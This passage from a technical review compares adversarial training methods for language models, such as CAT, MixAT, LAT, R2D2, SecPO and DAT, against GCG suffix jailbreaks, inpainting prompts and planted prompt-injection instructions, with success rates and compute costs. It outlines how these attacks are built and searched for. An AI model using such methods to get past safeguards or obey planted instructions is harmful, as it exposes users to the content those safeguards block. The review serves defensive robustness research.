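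Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why the protection from continuous adversarial training carries over to suffix attacks. They treat a prompt as a list of worked examples followed by a question, and a suffix attack as a change to the last few examples. They analyse a simplified transformer with linear attention, so their work helps explain the result but doesn't guarantee it for a real chat model.

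### Mixing in text attacks, and weighting the hard cases

*MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), trains on both text attacks and embedding attacks, on the reasoning that embedding attacks alone are fast but too narrow. Zhang and colleagues say it takes about as long to run as CAT. In their tests, GCG never succeeded against the MixAT version of Zephyr. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GCG succeeded 4% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B.

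Another way to get more from a cheap attack is to change how much each example counts. Ordinary training averages the losses, so a few examples on which the attack still works have little influence. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with

τ × log(average of exp(loss/τ))

where a small τ gives more weight to the largest losses. With τ = 1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder example gets 88% of the weight. Their method also adjusts τ during training. On Mistral-7B it lowered GCG's success after CAT from 32.5% to 17.5%, with no change to the attack and little extra computation. On Llama 3 one version lowered it from 22.5% to zero, but that model answered only 65% of simple harmless questions.

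### Comparing the costs on one task

The results above come from different models and tests, so R2D2 and CAT are hard to compare. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares them on one task, classifying film reviews. It also includes latent adversarial training (LAT), which works like CAT but perturbs the model's internal activations instead of the embeddings. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

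| Training | Trillions of operations per step | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT | 184.5 | 8% |
| LAT | 167 | 2% |
| LAT with a surrogate | 139.8 | 15% |

Training on GCG suffixes (R2D2) gave the least protection against GCG and took about 20 times as much computation as CAT. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with longer training, and it tied with CAT on two smaller models. Classifying reviews is also very different from refusing requests. Still, the real suffixes did not give a better defence than CAT's vectors on any of the three models.

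The last row is He and colleagues' own method, which tries to reduce the attack's computation further. In LAT, eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation. He and colleagues therefore compute the attack on a surrogate, a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed, and then train the full model on the result. They also train a small correction to the activations instead of training the weights. Together these changes cut the computation by an average of 29.6%.

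Experiments with the surrogate show how much the strength of the training attack matters. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the training attack used the full model, 33% with a quarter of the neurons removed, and 89% with half removed, close to the 97% with no defence. The choice of neurons mattered just as much, since removing a quarter at random, instead of those with the least influence on the loss, gave 95%. A training attack slightly mismatched to the real model can thus make the training nearly worthless, and an attack that takes ten gradients or fewer leaves little computation to save.

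### A negative result from prompt injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reported that embedding attacks did not work for training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore instructions planted in documents. The baseline used static text attacks, which insert the planted instructions with fixed templates and no search. The paper compared this baseline with six versions of an embedding attack, which inserted ten adjustable vectors at one of three places in the planted text and optimised them for five or ten steps.

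| Training attack | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors scattered at random | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Vectors at the end | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Static text gave 1.8%, better than all six, and the untrained model gave 98.1%. The stronger attacks also damaged the model more. With ten steps between sentences, it scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.7% with static text. Chen and colleagues used text attacks in the rest of their work.

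This need not contradict the results for CAT, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. The success rates in the table are for static text attacks, the kind on which the baseline had trained. These attacks succeeded against the baseline only 1.8% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. That low rate is also weak evidence of security, because adaptive attacks broke the same model 85% to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the models trained with embeddings, so we don't know whether those models would have done better or worse than the baseline.

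The task may also favour training on static text. A jailbreak request is itself harmful, and the model has to recognise this however the attacker disguises it. A planted instruction may be ordinary, such as a request for an anagram, and the model has to ignore it because of where it appears. A few fixed templates may be enough to teach this rule about position, at least against other fixed templates, whereas small shifts in the embeddings have no obvious connection to it.

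The form of the attack is a more likely reason than the type of model. CAT shifts every embedding in the request slightly, while Chen and colleagues inserted ten new vectors. The type of model is an unlikely reason, since Hu and colleagues got good results with CAT on Llama 3, the close predecessor of the model in the *SecPO* experiments.

They also used a different objective, DPO, which compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

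m = β × log[ p(y)/p₀(y) ] − β × log[ p(ŷ)/p₀(ŷ) ]

Here y is the reply that ignores the planted instruction, ŷ is the reply that obeys it, p is the trained model, p₀ is the frozen copy, and β is a constant. Both models read the attacked input. Suppose the frozen copy, which has no defence, gives y a probability of 5% and ŷ 90%. A trained model that gives each 40% is still very insecure, but with β at 0.1 its loss is 0.56, already below the starting value of 0.69, because DPO measures progress relative to the insecure frozen copy.

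Chen and colleagues' own loss, SecPO, computes the frozen copy's probabilities on the input without the planted instruction. On that input, the copy might give y 80% and ŷ 0.1%. The same half-secure model then has a loss of 1.08, so training pushes it harder. CAPO similarly gave the frozen copy the request without the attack in 2024, because training was unstable otherwise. The embedding experiments in *SecPO* did not use this improvement. However, the static baseline also used DPO, so the objective explains the difference only if DPO harms training with embedding attacks more than training with text attacks. Retraining the six versions with SecPO and testing them with adaptive attacks would settle most of this question.

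### Attacks written by a language model

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used a language model to write the training attacks. For each of 19,157 examples, this attacker model proposed eight versions of the planted instruction, the model in training responded, and a judge scored the responses. The attacker then revised its proposals, making 240 attempts per example. The table shows the success of three adaptive attacks that were not used in training.

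| Test attack | Static text, DPO | Written attacks, DPO | Written attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Better training attacks and a better loss both helped, and average scores on six usefulness tests did not fall. GCG had full access to the weights but succeeded only 5.8% of the time on the final model, even though the training had included no token-level search.

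The team also reused the saved attacks to train a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without any new search. Genetic search then succeeded on 13.3% of examples, compared with 93.7% after training on static text. The min-max formulation calls for attacks on the current weights, but here attacks on another model provided most of the benefit. Developers can therefore run a search once and use the results many times.

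Chen and colleagues rejected gradient-based text attacks as too slow, since the fastest take about one GPU-minute per example. On their data that comes to 319 GPU-hours. Their own training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, excluding the attacker and judge models, which ran on Google's servers. A fast token-level optimiser would have needed a similar amount of compute, so by 2026 compute alone was no longer a decisive reason to avoid one.

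### Requests that the training never covers

Hu and colleagues separate two errors in adversarial training. The first is failing to find the worst change to a given training request. The second is training on too few kinds of request, so that the model refuses a request in the form it was trained on but complies when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into another language. A better search over suffixes reduces only the first error, so even a perfect optimiser would leave the second.

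Inpainting, the attack used to measure the gap, gives a diffusion language model the opening of a compliant reply and has it fill in a prompt that could have led to that reply. The prompts read naturally and do not depend on the model under attack. The results are for Llama-3-8B, and the last column counts a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Inpainting | Any attack |
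|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainting prompts with CAT (DAT) | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Models that almost always withstood GCG failed against naturally worded prompts most of the time. This version of MixAT adds GCG attacks to the training, which barely changed that result.

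Their solution, DAT, generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, keeps the 16 that work best on the target model, and runs CAT on those. DAT has an advantage in the inpainting figures because it trained on prompts from the same method. An attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time against the model trained on inpainting prompts alone, without the embedding attack, which shows that both parts are necessary. DAT and CAT also cut the share of harmless but risky-sounding questions that the model answered, from 66% to 46%.

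The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. After the team adjusted for how often each model refused harmless questions, training on the 16 best prompts per request stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 worst. Training on a single good prompt per request stopped 46%.

### Whether the optimiser is still missing

Adversarial training now partly avoids the need for the discrete optimiser that Jain and colleagues asked for. Training on embedding attacks provides most of the resistance to suffixes with a tiny fraction of GCG's computation, and it works because training, unlike attacking, doesn't need real tokens. Attacks written by language models cover wordings that a token search would seldom find. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from these two kinds of attack than from a version of GCG that ran a hundred times faster.

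The case for a better optimiser is now stronger for testing models than for training them. Most of the low figures above come from GCG, and ADC's success against R2D2 shows that testing with GCG can overstate a model's robustness. None of these training studies tested its models with the tuned or agent-designed optimisers from *Claudini*, which are much stronger on some models. The 4% and 5% rates for CAT and MixAT may therefore be too low.

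Token-level attacks might still improve the training itself, since GCG succeeded on up to a third of requests against some models trained with CAT. At one GPU-minute each, attacking 10,000 examples from scratch would take about 170 GPU-hours, not much more than R2D2 used in 2024. Researchers could test this by spending that budget on a fast token-level optimiser in one run and on embedding attacks in another, then attacking both models with an optimiser that neither had trained against.
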